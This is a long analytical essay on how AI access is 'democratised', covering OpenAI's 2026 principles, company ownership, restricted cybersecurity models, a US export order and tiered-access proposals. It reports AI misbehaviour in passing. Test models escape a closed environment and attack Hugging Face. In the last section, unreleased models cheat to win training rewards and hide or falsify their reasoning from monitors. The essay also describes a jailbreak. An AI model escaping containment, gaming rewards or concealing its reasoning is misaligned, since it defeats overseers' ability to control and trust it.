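The June plan makes this combination more likely. Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and they think it may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If they are right, the use of AI that gives the most power will happen inside the companies that own the models. Everyone else could have a personal AGI, but those companies would decide how capable it was and when it improved.

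### What users gain and what OpenAI can take back

People clearly gain from using AI, but some of those gains depend on continued access. A tenant who uses ChatGPT to write a successful appeal against an eviction keeps the flat even if OpenAI closes the account the next day, and a student who learns algebra from it still knows algebra. A small firm that runs its customer service on the same model keeps its gain only while the service, the price and the model's behaviour stay roughly the same.

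OpenAI has shown how quickly those can change. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users had built routines around the old model or grown attached to it. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. The protest shows that customers have some influence, especially when they can leave for a competitor. But they had no right to the model, and OpenAI decided who could keep using it and for how long.

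A tool such as ChatGPT also changes a person's position relative to other people, and landlords can use it as well as tenants. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) treats computing capacity as a measure of what people can do and argues that every individual, business and country needs its own "slice of compute". It reports that a typical power user consumes seven times as much as a typical user. By that measure, the people who already get the most from AI are pulling ahead, and OpenAI sells them subscriptions that help them do so. The essay proposes helping other users catch up, which may work for people who don't know how to get more from AI but not for those who can't afford a $200 monthly plan.

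In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues accuse technology companies of borrowing the language of democracy without considering how to ensure collective governance. They open with the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a toy kit containing real uranium that American parents could buy their children in the 1950s. The toy illustrates the difference between access and collective governance, because owning one gave a child no more say over nuclear weapons or power stations.

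### The electricity comparison

Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where it provided light after dark, pumped water and powered radios. They argue that the deeper benefits came from what people later chose to do with it. The comparison fairly explains why access to a general-purpose technology matters, but it leaves out how rural America got electricity.

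Private companies wired the cities but judged most farms too expensive to reach. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten urban homes had electricity, compared with roughly one farm in ten. From 1935 the federal government lent money for rural power lines, much of it to co-operatives whose customers owned them and elected their boards. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had power. In the cities, state commissions had regulated private suppliers since the early twentieth century, approving their prices and requiring them to serve everyone in their area on similar terms.

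So electricity's history supports wide access, but also public finance, regulated prices, a duty to serve and voting rights for rural customers. OpenAI's users have none of these. OpenAI also sets and enforces rules on what people may do with its models, whereas an electricity company doesn't control what its customers plug in. OpenAI decides what is reasonable under Altman's promise to give users as much autonomy "as we reasonably can".

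The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect. Governments regulated electricity so heavily partly because running two sets of wires down every street makes little sense, so most customers had a single supplier. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini the same day, so competition provides some of the protection that regulators gave electricity customers. It will provide less if assistants accumulate years of personal history, or if the cost of computing leaves only two or three companies able to compete.

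### Whether shared power makes society safer

Altman and Pachocki's third claim is that concentrated power makes societies fragile, while widely shared power makes them "more resilient, adaptable, and free". They use resilience to mean the ability of people and institutions to anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption by AI. On this view, when more people and organisations have AI, more of them can find faults, prepare defences and repair damage. Altman's examples are using models to secure open-source software and developing countermeasures that would work against any new pathogen.

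The argument is partly right, because thousands of organisations maintain the software that hospitals and banks depend on, and a few AI companies cannot fix all of it for them. But if a billion people rely on one company's models, a single outage, security breach or bad update can affect them all at once. The resilience that comes from variety requires several suppliers and some models that people run themselves, and OpenAI's hosted service provides neither. Altman and Pachocki mention "open ecosystems" among the things that matter, but do not explain what OpenAI would open.

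Attackers are the more obvious difficulty. Suppose an AI model can find a serious flaw in software that 10,000 organisations use, and attackers and defenders get the model on the same day. If 95% of the organisations install a fix within a month, 500 are still exposed, and an attacker may need only one. If defenders get the model two months earlier and 99.5% have installed the fix by the time attackers get it, 50 are exposed. Everyone ends up with the same access in both cases, but giving it to defenders first greatly reduces the damage. Seger and colleagues made a similar point about misuse in 2023, suggesting that a developer could democratise use cautiously, in stages.

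OpenAI has acted on this reasoning, for example by offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, only to vetted users. The comparison with cars in a footnote to the June plan supports such restrictions. Altman and Pachocki point out that cars became broadly beneficial because societies built seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests around them. They add that the goal was never to stop people driving. But a licence requirement does stop people from driving until they pass a test, and governments made most of these measures compulsory. Congress passed the first federal car safety law in 1966, about 70 years after American cars first went on sale.

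Restricting public access would not remove every danger either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise they were its own. The attack did not depend on misuse by the public, which gives some support to the claim that concentrating AI in a few laboratories is dangerous, but not to the idea that more ChatGPT users would have made anyone safer.

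### Why the computing has to be so large

Altman acknowledges that OpenAI does things "that look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. He attributes these decisions to a belief in universal prosperity, since everyone can have capable AI only if there is enough computing power to run it and the price falls.

A rough calculation supports the first half of that claim. Giving each of the world's 8.2 billion people the equivalent of a hundredth of a data-centre chip, or about 14 minutes of a whole chip's time a day, would take 82 million chips. This share would be generous for someone who only chats, but perhaps too little for someone whose agents work all day. Assuming each chip costs roughly $25,000 and draws one kilowatt, the chips would cost about $2 trillion and use about a sixth as much electricity as the United States. More efficient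 models could reduce these amounts several times over, but the totals would still be enormous.

OpenAI's actual commitments are on that scale. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites reports that the company has promised to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres, and that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year by the autumn. The commitments are about 13 times its annual revenue, though it will pay for them over many years. The spending is partly meant to support the cycle in which lower prices attract use and use pays for more capacity.

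Very few organisations can raise hundreds of billions of dollars, so if wide access depends on spending at this level, only a few companies will be able to provide it. Altman wants to avoid a world in which a small handful of companies control AI, but his plan requires a small handful of companies to own most of the computers. The comparison with electricity again suggests a solution, because large power stations can serve people who have a vote on how the stations are run. Another solution is open-weight release, which lets many hosts run the same model. Unlike building data centres, either option would require OpenAI to give up some control.

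### What OpenAI concedes

Altman himself concedes the most important objection, that access alone is not enough. Under democratisation, he writes that "in addition to giving everyone access", OpenAI must ensure that key decisions about AI are made through democratic processes and not by AI laboratories alone. This is the distinction Seger and colleagues drew between democratising use and democratising governance, and few AI companies have stated it so clearly. He does not specify which decisions are key or what process would settle them. In June, OpenAI repeated the five principles at the start of its policy agenda but cut each to about its first sentence, which left out the commitment to democratic decisions.

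He also writes that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that spreading power makes society resilient, because if that were always true, no trade-off would be needed. The claim can only be that wide access helps with some capabilities and at some times, and somebody must judge which ones and when.

So far OpenAI has made that judgement itself. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its new model "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level, and concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards, because its safety framework had never specified them for such a model.

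Altman and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could co-ordinate the leading AI projects and slow frontier development when safety requires it. They admit that commercial and national competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down.

### The 2018 charter and the 2026 principles

The charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018 was already concerned with concentrated power, but it proposed a different remedy.

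| Question | Charter, 2018 | Principles and plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How does OpenAI prevent concentrated power? | It uses its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoids uses that "unduly concentrate power" | It gives as many people as possible general AI of their own |
| Who makes the key decisions? | OpenAI, whose "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | Democratic processes as well as AI laboratories |
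| What would restrain a dangerous race? | OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI, and help it | An international organisation could co-ordinate a slowdown |

In 2018 OpenAI presented itself as a trustee that would look after a powerful technology on humanity's behalf. By 2026 it was promising to hand the technology over, which is more democratic on paper because a trustee doesn't have to consult anyone. But the 2018 document made a firmer promise: OpenAI would stop competing with a rival and assist it, typically if the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI could keep that promise without waiting for any government, but the 2026 principles and plan don't mention it.

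The promise still stands, at least formally. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which settled the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, requires the company to publish the charter as the description of the principles it will use to pursue its mission. OpenAI signed no such agreement about its 2026 principles. Not For Private Gain found the charter still on OpenAI's website in September 2026 and asked the company to confirm that it would honour the promise. The question has become more immediate because Altman had said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

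### Public input that OpenAI could ignore

OpenAI had been experimenting with public input for three years before Altman wrote that key decisions should be democratic. In 2023 its non-profit offered ten $100,000 grants to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It said the results would not bind the company, at least for the moment.

Two years later, OpenAI ran a consultation of its own, surveying more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). It compared their views with the Model Spec, its rulebook for the models, found that people largely agreed with it, and changed some of the rules where they disagreed. OpenAI has since described such exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves.

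Unlike many consultations, the survey had an effect. But OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the survey and decided which disagreements to act on, and it could have ignored them all. The survey also covered how a model should answer people, not whether to train a more powerful one, whom to sell it to or how to divide the money.

A third exercise did deal with money. In July 2025 the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), a panel OpenAI had convened, urged the non-profit to "go big, and go bold" in closing economic gaps and paying for civic infrastructure. This too was advice, which the board could accept or reject. In each case, OpenAI had not agreed in advance to do what the public, or a representative sample of it, decided.

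### Who owns OpenAI, and who controls it

When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032.

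The foundation's stake is a real step towards democratising profits. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued it at about $130 billion and promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for defences against AI's risks. By the end of 2025 the stake was worth about $167 billion including rights to further shares, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of that value, but it had owned the shares for only two months, so that is weak evidence of how generous it is. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Not For Private Gain contrasted this with the 5% of assets that American law requires private foundations to pay out annually. Five per cent of the foundation's stake, then worth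 nearly $200 billion, would be about $10 billion.

The restructuring also removed the 2019 limit on investors' profits, so the non-profit lost its claim to everything above that limit. The limit would have mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily rich, but that is the future Altman says he does not want a few people to own. If it happened, the foundation would now get its proportional share, plus whatever the extra shares added.

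The foundation owns about a quarter of the company but controls it by appointing every director. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and directors deciding on safety must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally asked for models to be delayed twice, and had caused other delays by requesting more information.

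These powers are unusual for a company of OpenAI's size, but the people who hold them are mostly supervising themselves. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign's assessment from late 2026, counted 11 foundation directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Kolter and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that September. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The directors have a legal duty to the public, but the public cannot choose or dismiss them.

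### The case against more participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, gives five reasons not to remedy this by involving more people in more of these decisions.

The first is that calls for participation rest on weak grounds, because they do not respond to any real demand for legitimacy. A government that taxes and imprisons people needs their authorisation, but it is less clear that a company choosing the tone of a chatbot does. Second, participation duplicates existing institutions such as legislatures, courts and regulators. Third, it uses up time and money, which can itself cause injustice. For example, a public meeting on a weekday afternoon favours people who can spare the time. Fourth, it is morally short-sighted, since a crowd may overlook serious problems and create new ones. Finally, Himmelreich considers it the wrong response to the injustices that prompt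 people to demand it. A discrimination law and a tribunal would probably help someone rejected by a biased hiring program more than a seat on a panel would.

He proposes instead making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, so that the agencies that already make binding decisions are more accountable to the public.

OpenAI's record supports him surprisingly well. Its grants, survey and commission produced advice, while the binding terms came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected officials using ordinary legal powers. In return for not opposing the restructuring, California's attorney general secured the safety committee's authority, yearly public reports, 21 days' notice before any change of control and the right to take disputes to a court in San Francisco.

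Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, answer sceptics like Himmelreich more generally. They identify eight arguments against democratising AI that look plausible but rest on misconceptions, though they accept that it may have real drawbacks. Some of Himmelreich's objections apply mainly to open-ended participation. A citizens' assembly that paid its members for their time would cost money, but it would not favour people with more spare time. His point about legitimacy also looks weaker for a frontier developer than for most companies. If Altman is right that society may have to give up some freedom to use AI in exchange for safety, whoever makes that decision is making a political choice for many people who are not the developer's customers.

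The best reply, though, is to the claim that participation duplicates existing institutions. California's attorney general could bargain with OpenAI because it had begun as a charity, and the state supervises charitable assets. Charity law gave him no comparable power over Google or Meta, which have always been ordinary businesses. The negotiations were also private, so the people he represented could not tell him which terms mattered most to them. An assembly could have conveyed those priorities without replacing him, and Himmelreich's own proposal to make such offices more democratic would allow for one.

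## April to December 2026: the strongest models withheld from the public

Nineteen days before Altman published his principles, Anthropic announced a model that it did not plan to offer to the public. Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but its skill at programming made it better than all but the best human experts at finding flaws in software. It could also write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

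On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI had also held back GPT-2 in 2019, but Anthropic had much firmer evidence of danger because it could name flaws that the software's maintainers had since repaired.

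Security experts doubted that withholding the model would help for long. Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, one of the 11 partners, expected a model with similar abilities to be circulating within weeks or months, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use*. Researchers at the security firm Aisle found that widely available models could already detect some of the same flaws. Aisle's chief executive, Stanislav Fort, thought a restriction made more sense if the worry was about writing exploits rather than finding bugs. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it decided what users it had not checked could do.

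### Two ways of choosing defenders

OpenAI had been running Trusted Access for Cyber since February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) pointed out that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from the code's owner or from someone planning to attack it. OpenAI's models and filters therefore blocked some honest security work. Under the scheme, people who proved their identity would be refused less often, and those who needed still more access could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

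A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) listed "democratized access" as its first principle and defined the goal as making the tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and said it was not appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, Willison (2026) noted that an individual could qualify with a photo of a government ID. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*), and Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

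OpenAI used "democratized" to mean that everyone who applies faces the same published test. That is fair, but it is more like licensing people to use the models than giving them a vote, and OpenAI both sold the models and ran the test. An identity check can't show what someone intends, but it does make a dishonest user easier to trace and cut off.

OpenAI did not extend this procedure to its most permissive models. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refuses fewer requests, only to security companies, organisations and researchers it had vetted. On 7 May it limited the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had reserved its most permissive tools for invited users since February, so this was less of a retreat than it appeared, even though it came within weeks of Altman's remark.

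OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrated the three levels of access with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit but offered defensive help, such as a program to detect affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the live attack. A model cannot verify that a user has permission to attack a website, so at this level OpenAI relies on vetting users and monitoring what they do.

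The two schemes differed most in the spring.

| Question | Anthropic, April to June | OpenAI, April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualified? | Organisations whose software many others rely on; for most of those added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people | Individuals and teams who verified their identity and did defensive work; for GPT-5.5-Cyber, defenders of critical infrastructure |
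| Who decided? | Anthropic, which consulted the US government about the June expansion | OpenAI, partly through automated checks |
| How many? | About 50 organisations in April and 200 in June | A target of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with far fewer at the top level |
| What did admission unlock? | A more capable model than any Anthropic sold to the public | Fewer refusals from a model that was already on sale |
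| What did everyone else get? | Weaker Claude models until 9 June | GPT-5.5, which refused riskier security work |

If the security officer at a small hospital had wanted to check its booking software in May 2026, Anthropic probably would not have admitted the hospital, because an attack on it would not affect millions of people. The officer could have applied to OpenAI with an ID and, if approved, used GPT-5.5 for most of the job. In their announcements, neither company offered rejected applicants an appeal to anyone outside the company.

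### What each company stood to gain

Anthropic's safety case rested on giving defenders a head start. That helps only if they use the time to repair flaws, and it helps much less if the repairs take longer than the head start lasts. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them.

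OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale only about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested both on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. A difference of one run is too small to rank the two, but no earlier model had completed the test. GPT-5.5's safeguards still made it hard for the public to use those skills, so defenders kept an advantage, but only while the safeguards held.

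OpenAI could argue for wider access on safety grounds, since attackers also target smaller organisations. Anthropic accepted part of this argument in June, when it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if that meant only 200,000, Anthropic's 200 partners were about 0.1% of the total. That comparison understates how many people the partners protected, because a repair to an operating system helps everyone who installs it. A larger scheme also has more accounts that could be stolen or misused. If this happened to one approved account in a thousand, it would affect five accounts in a scheme of 5,000.

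Both companies also had commercial reasons to limit access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Scarcity made the model more desirable, and its first users worked for some of the world's largest software buyers. Anthropic gave participants a total of up to $100 million in credits, an average of about $2 million each, after which the model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Some partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so they had a tool that their smaller competitors lacked.

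Anthropic gave up the revenue it could have earned by selling its model more widely, which counts against the view that its warnings were only marketing. OpenAI had a model that was at most slightly weaker and a much larger public following, so it gained by offering access to people Anthropic had turned away and by calling this democratic. Each company made the safety argument that suited its market position. Both arguments could still be right, but neither company was well placed to judge them.

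Their choices also influenced whose systems would be safer. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do such work. Meanwhile, it kept much of its selection private, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the organisations it added in June. Publishing the names might have shown attackers where to look for unrepaired flaws, but withholding them meant that outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had followed its own criterion.

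### The order to shut out foreigners

On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It was the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but its safeguards passed risky questions about hacking and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted organisations could use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards removed.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order relied on export controls, which usually restrict sales of goods such as weapons and advanced chips. These controls can also apply inside the country, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI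 Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An address or a payment card can suggest where a customer lives, but not their nationality. Business customers made the problem harder, since one company's software might send requests from employees of several nationalities.

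The government's immediate concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one in Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

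Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its general point about jailbreaks is sound. Officials initially wanted it to make Fable's safeguards impossible to circumvent, which security experts told WIRED could not be done. Ground News' *Claude Explains Why "Claude Fable 5 Is Currently Unavailable"* includes WIRED's report and one from the *Washington Post*, which said the White House had raised security concerns about 50 existing users and 111 that Anthropic planned to add. If so, the government was also contesting Anthropic's right to choose who got the restricted model.

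Politics may have contributed. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former administration official, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The article also reports that the company had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A long ban could have damaged the sale, so Anthropic had a strong reason to settle.

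The government eased the order in the last week of June, letting a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

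These terms were much milder than a demand for unbreakable safeguards, but they gave the government a lasting role in decisions about access. At first Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026). Only a month earlier, Project Glasswing had admitted organisations in more than 15 countries.

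Hosted access had always depended on the developer's continuing consent. For users outside the United States, it now visibly depended on the American government's consent as well, which some European lawmakers called a "kill switch". An elected government had made the decision, and such a government has a better claim to authority than a company. But most of the people affected could not vote in American elections, and the letter to Anthropic did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It complained that this order involved no such process.

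OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. In late June it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". By July, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 through its ordinary API.

### What a word count can prove

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe it. The *Financial Times* counted words related to risk, regulation or restrictions in official statements, social media posts and articles from 2026 by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. The rate was 5 per 1,000 words for Anthropic and 0.6 for OpenAI, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

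The gap is too large to be an accident, and it supports the claim that Anthropic's public writing focused far more on danger and control. But it is a gap in rates, so it does not show that Anthropic issued more warnings. If Anthropic had published 100,000 words and OpenAI 830,000, each would have used about 500 of the counted words. A company that publishes many product announcements will also have a lower rate than one whose chief executive writes long essays about policy, even if their views are identical.

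The count also includes words that had little to do with frightening anyone. Anthropic spent much of the year in a dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions on the use of its models, and a statement opposing a restriction can contain the word as often as one demanding it. Word frequency also cannot show whether a warning was sincere or accurate, which would have to be settled before anyone could call it fear-based marketing.

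The count is even weaker evidence about what caused the order. It compares two companies, one that received an order and one that received a request, which differed in many other ways. OpenAI, for example, had not quarrelled with the Pentagon. The government also restricted GPT-5.6, although OpenAI used the counted words about an eighth as often as Anthropic. That suggests the models' abilities worried officials whatever the companies said about them, though Anthropic's language may have made a harsher response easier to justify.

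### Vetted access becomes normal

In the second half of the year, the two companies' schemes grew more alike. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the greatest risk comes from people who can steer a model directly. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested fixes cannot ask the model to write an exploit. The small hospital could now get much of what it needed if it had Claude's Enterprise plan.

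This arrangement lets people benefit from a model without controlling it, as Seger and colleagues had suggested for drug discovery. It works best when the useful result is easy to define in advance. A researcher who does not yet know what to ask needs to experiment with the model, which a fixed product does not allow.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a broader Cyber Verification Program with three levels. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its publicly available models blocked most security work, and each higher level removed more of the blocks. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), individuals and organisations could apply for the lowest level, which covered work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks, but only organisations could apply for the next, which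 covered simulated attacks on systems they had permission to test. Existing Glasswing members moved to the top level. Applicants had to let Anthropic retain their data, and higher levels required stricter identity and security checks.

Anthropic had thus adopted something close to OpenAI's system of application and verification. OpenAI still offered its most permissive tools first to a small number of approved customers, as it did when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

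The restrictions mainly affected work that could help someone attack a computer or make a biological weapon. By November, Anthropic was selling the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2 and to vetted security teams and life scientists as Mythos 5.2. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the public could use nearly all of the model's general ability. The price of the restricted version had also fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

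### A proposal to sort all AI into three tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI had designed their access levels for their own products. That autumn, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposed that public institutions set similar levels for every AI system. It argued that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, acts more independently and could cause more harm.

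| Tier | Intended for | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Students, teachers and the public, using systems with deliberately limited abilities | Open weights where possible; anonymous use allowed |
| AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration, identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | High-stakes work in areas such as defence, finance and infrastructure | Vetted organisations and purposes only; full records of use; no public download |

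An assessor would score each system from 1 to 3 on capability, independence, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of its declared purpose and proven safety. The highest score would set the system's tier. A mathematics tutor for schools would score 1 for purpose, but if it ran on a frontier model it would score 3 for capability, so it would go in tier 3. This stops a developer from avoiding controls by calling a powerful system educational.

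Read literally, the same rule would reserve frontier models for vetted organisations, so individuals would lose Fable 5.2 and the strongest models in ChatGPT's paid plans, even for writing letters. A less drastic option, which Anthropic took by splitting Fable from Mythos, is to restrict particular abilities and leave the rest of the model available. That option depends on safeguards that someone may break, and Toh and Jain could reasonably prefer a rule that does not. But they would have to show that the extra safety outweighs what millions of ordinary users would lose.

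Toh and Jain also express the scheme as a formula, X ≤ B. X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). B is a limit that falls as capability, independence or potential harm increases, and rises with proven safety. Toh and Jain do not specify how quickly the limit falls, so two regulators could follow the formula exactly and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The result depends on how much risk the regulator will tolerate. That is a political choice, and the proposal leaves it to the regulator without giving the people affected any part in it.

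Toh and Jain's scheme would have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, define the tiers and check developers' evidence, which would remove the conflict of interest in letting companies assess their own customers. However, no such body had authority over access worldwide. Toh and Jain acknowledge that the scheme needs countries to co-ordinate, that some developers would publish powerful models anyway, and that it would concentrate capability in fewer hands. They hope that a broad middle tier would limit the harm from that concentration.

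Tier 3 is also hard to define because the frontier keeps moving. If it means the best models of the day, last year's dangerous model becomes available to the public when better ones arrive, although it is no less dangerous. If it means a fixed level of dangerous ability, more and more models will reach it, including cheap ones, and the public will have access to a shrinking share of existing AI.

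### Models that never leave the company

All of these schemes assume that a developer intends to let someone outside the company use its best model. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed these models could be sold safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

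The worry had moved from how customers might use a model to how the model itself might act. The sources said the internal models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Training rewards a model for passing tasks, and more capable models had become better at cheating to get the reward. Developers used to monitor models by reading the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, but the most advanced ones sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version.

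The sources were anonymous, and Axios did not publish test results that outsiders could examine. But there were many sources, and neither company denied the central claim in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, but warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An unreleased OpenAI model had already demonstrated this risk by taking part in the attack on Hugging Face.

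A company that reserves a model for internal use loses the income from selling access to it, but gains an advantage over firms that have only the public version. Scarcity would then benefit the developer itself, not just its chosen customers, which is close to the future Altman had warned against in April.

OpenAI's definition of democratised access does not rule out that future. If a company concludes that any outside use would be unsafe, it could withhold a model from everyone outside the company and still be making it "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse".

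People outside the companies could still benefit from what the withheld models produced. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and any mathematician can now build on the proof. Mills describes a possible extension in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves but sell products based on them for science, mathematics and business.

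In that arrangement, the company chooses which problems the model works on, and it has the most reason to choose profitable ones. Astronomers face a similar shortage of time on shared telescopes, so they apply for it and panels of other scientists award it. AI companies could set aside part of a restricted model's working time for outside questions and let an independent panel select them. A team studying a neglected disease could then get an answer without having access to the model. This would be more than generosity only if the company couldn't overrule the panel or cancel the allocation when computing power ran short, though it would still need some way to refuse dangerous questions.

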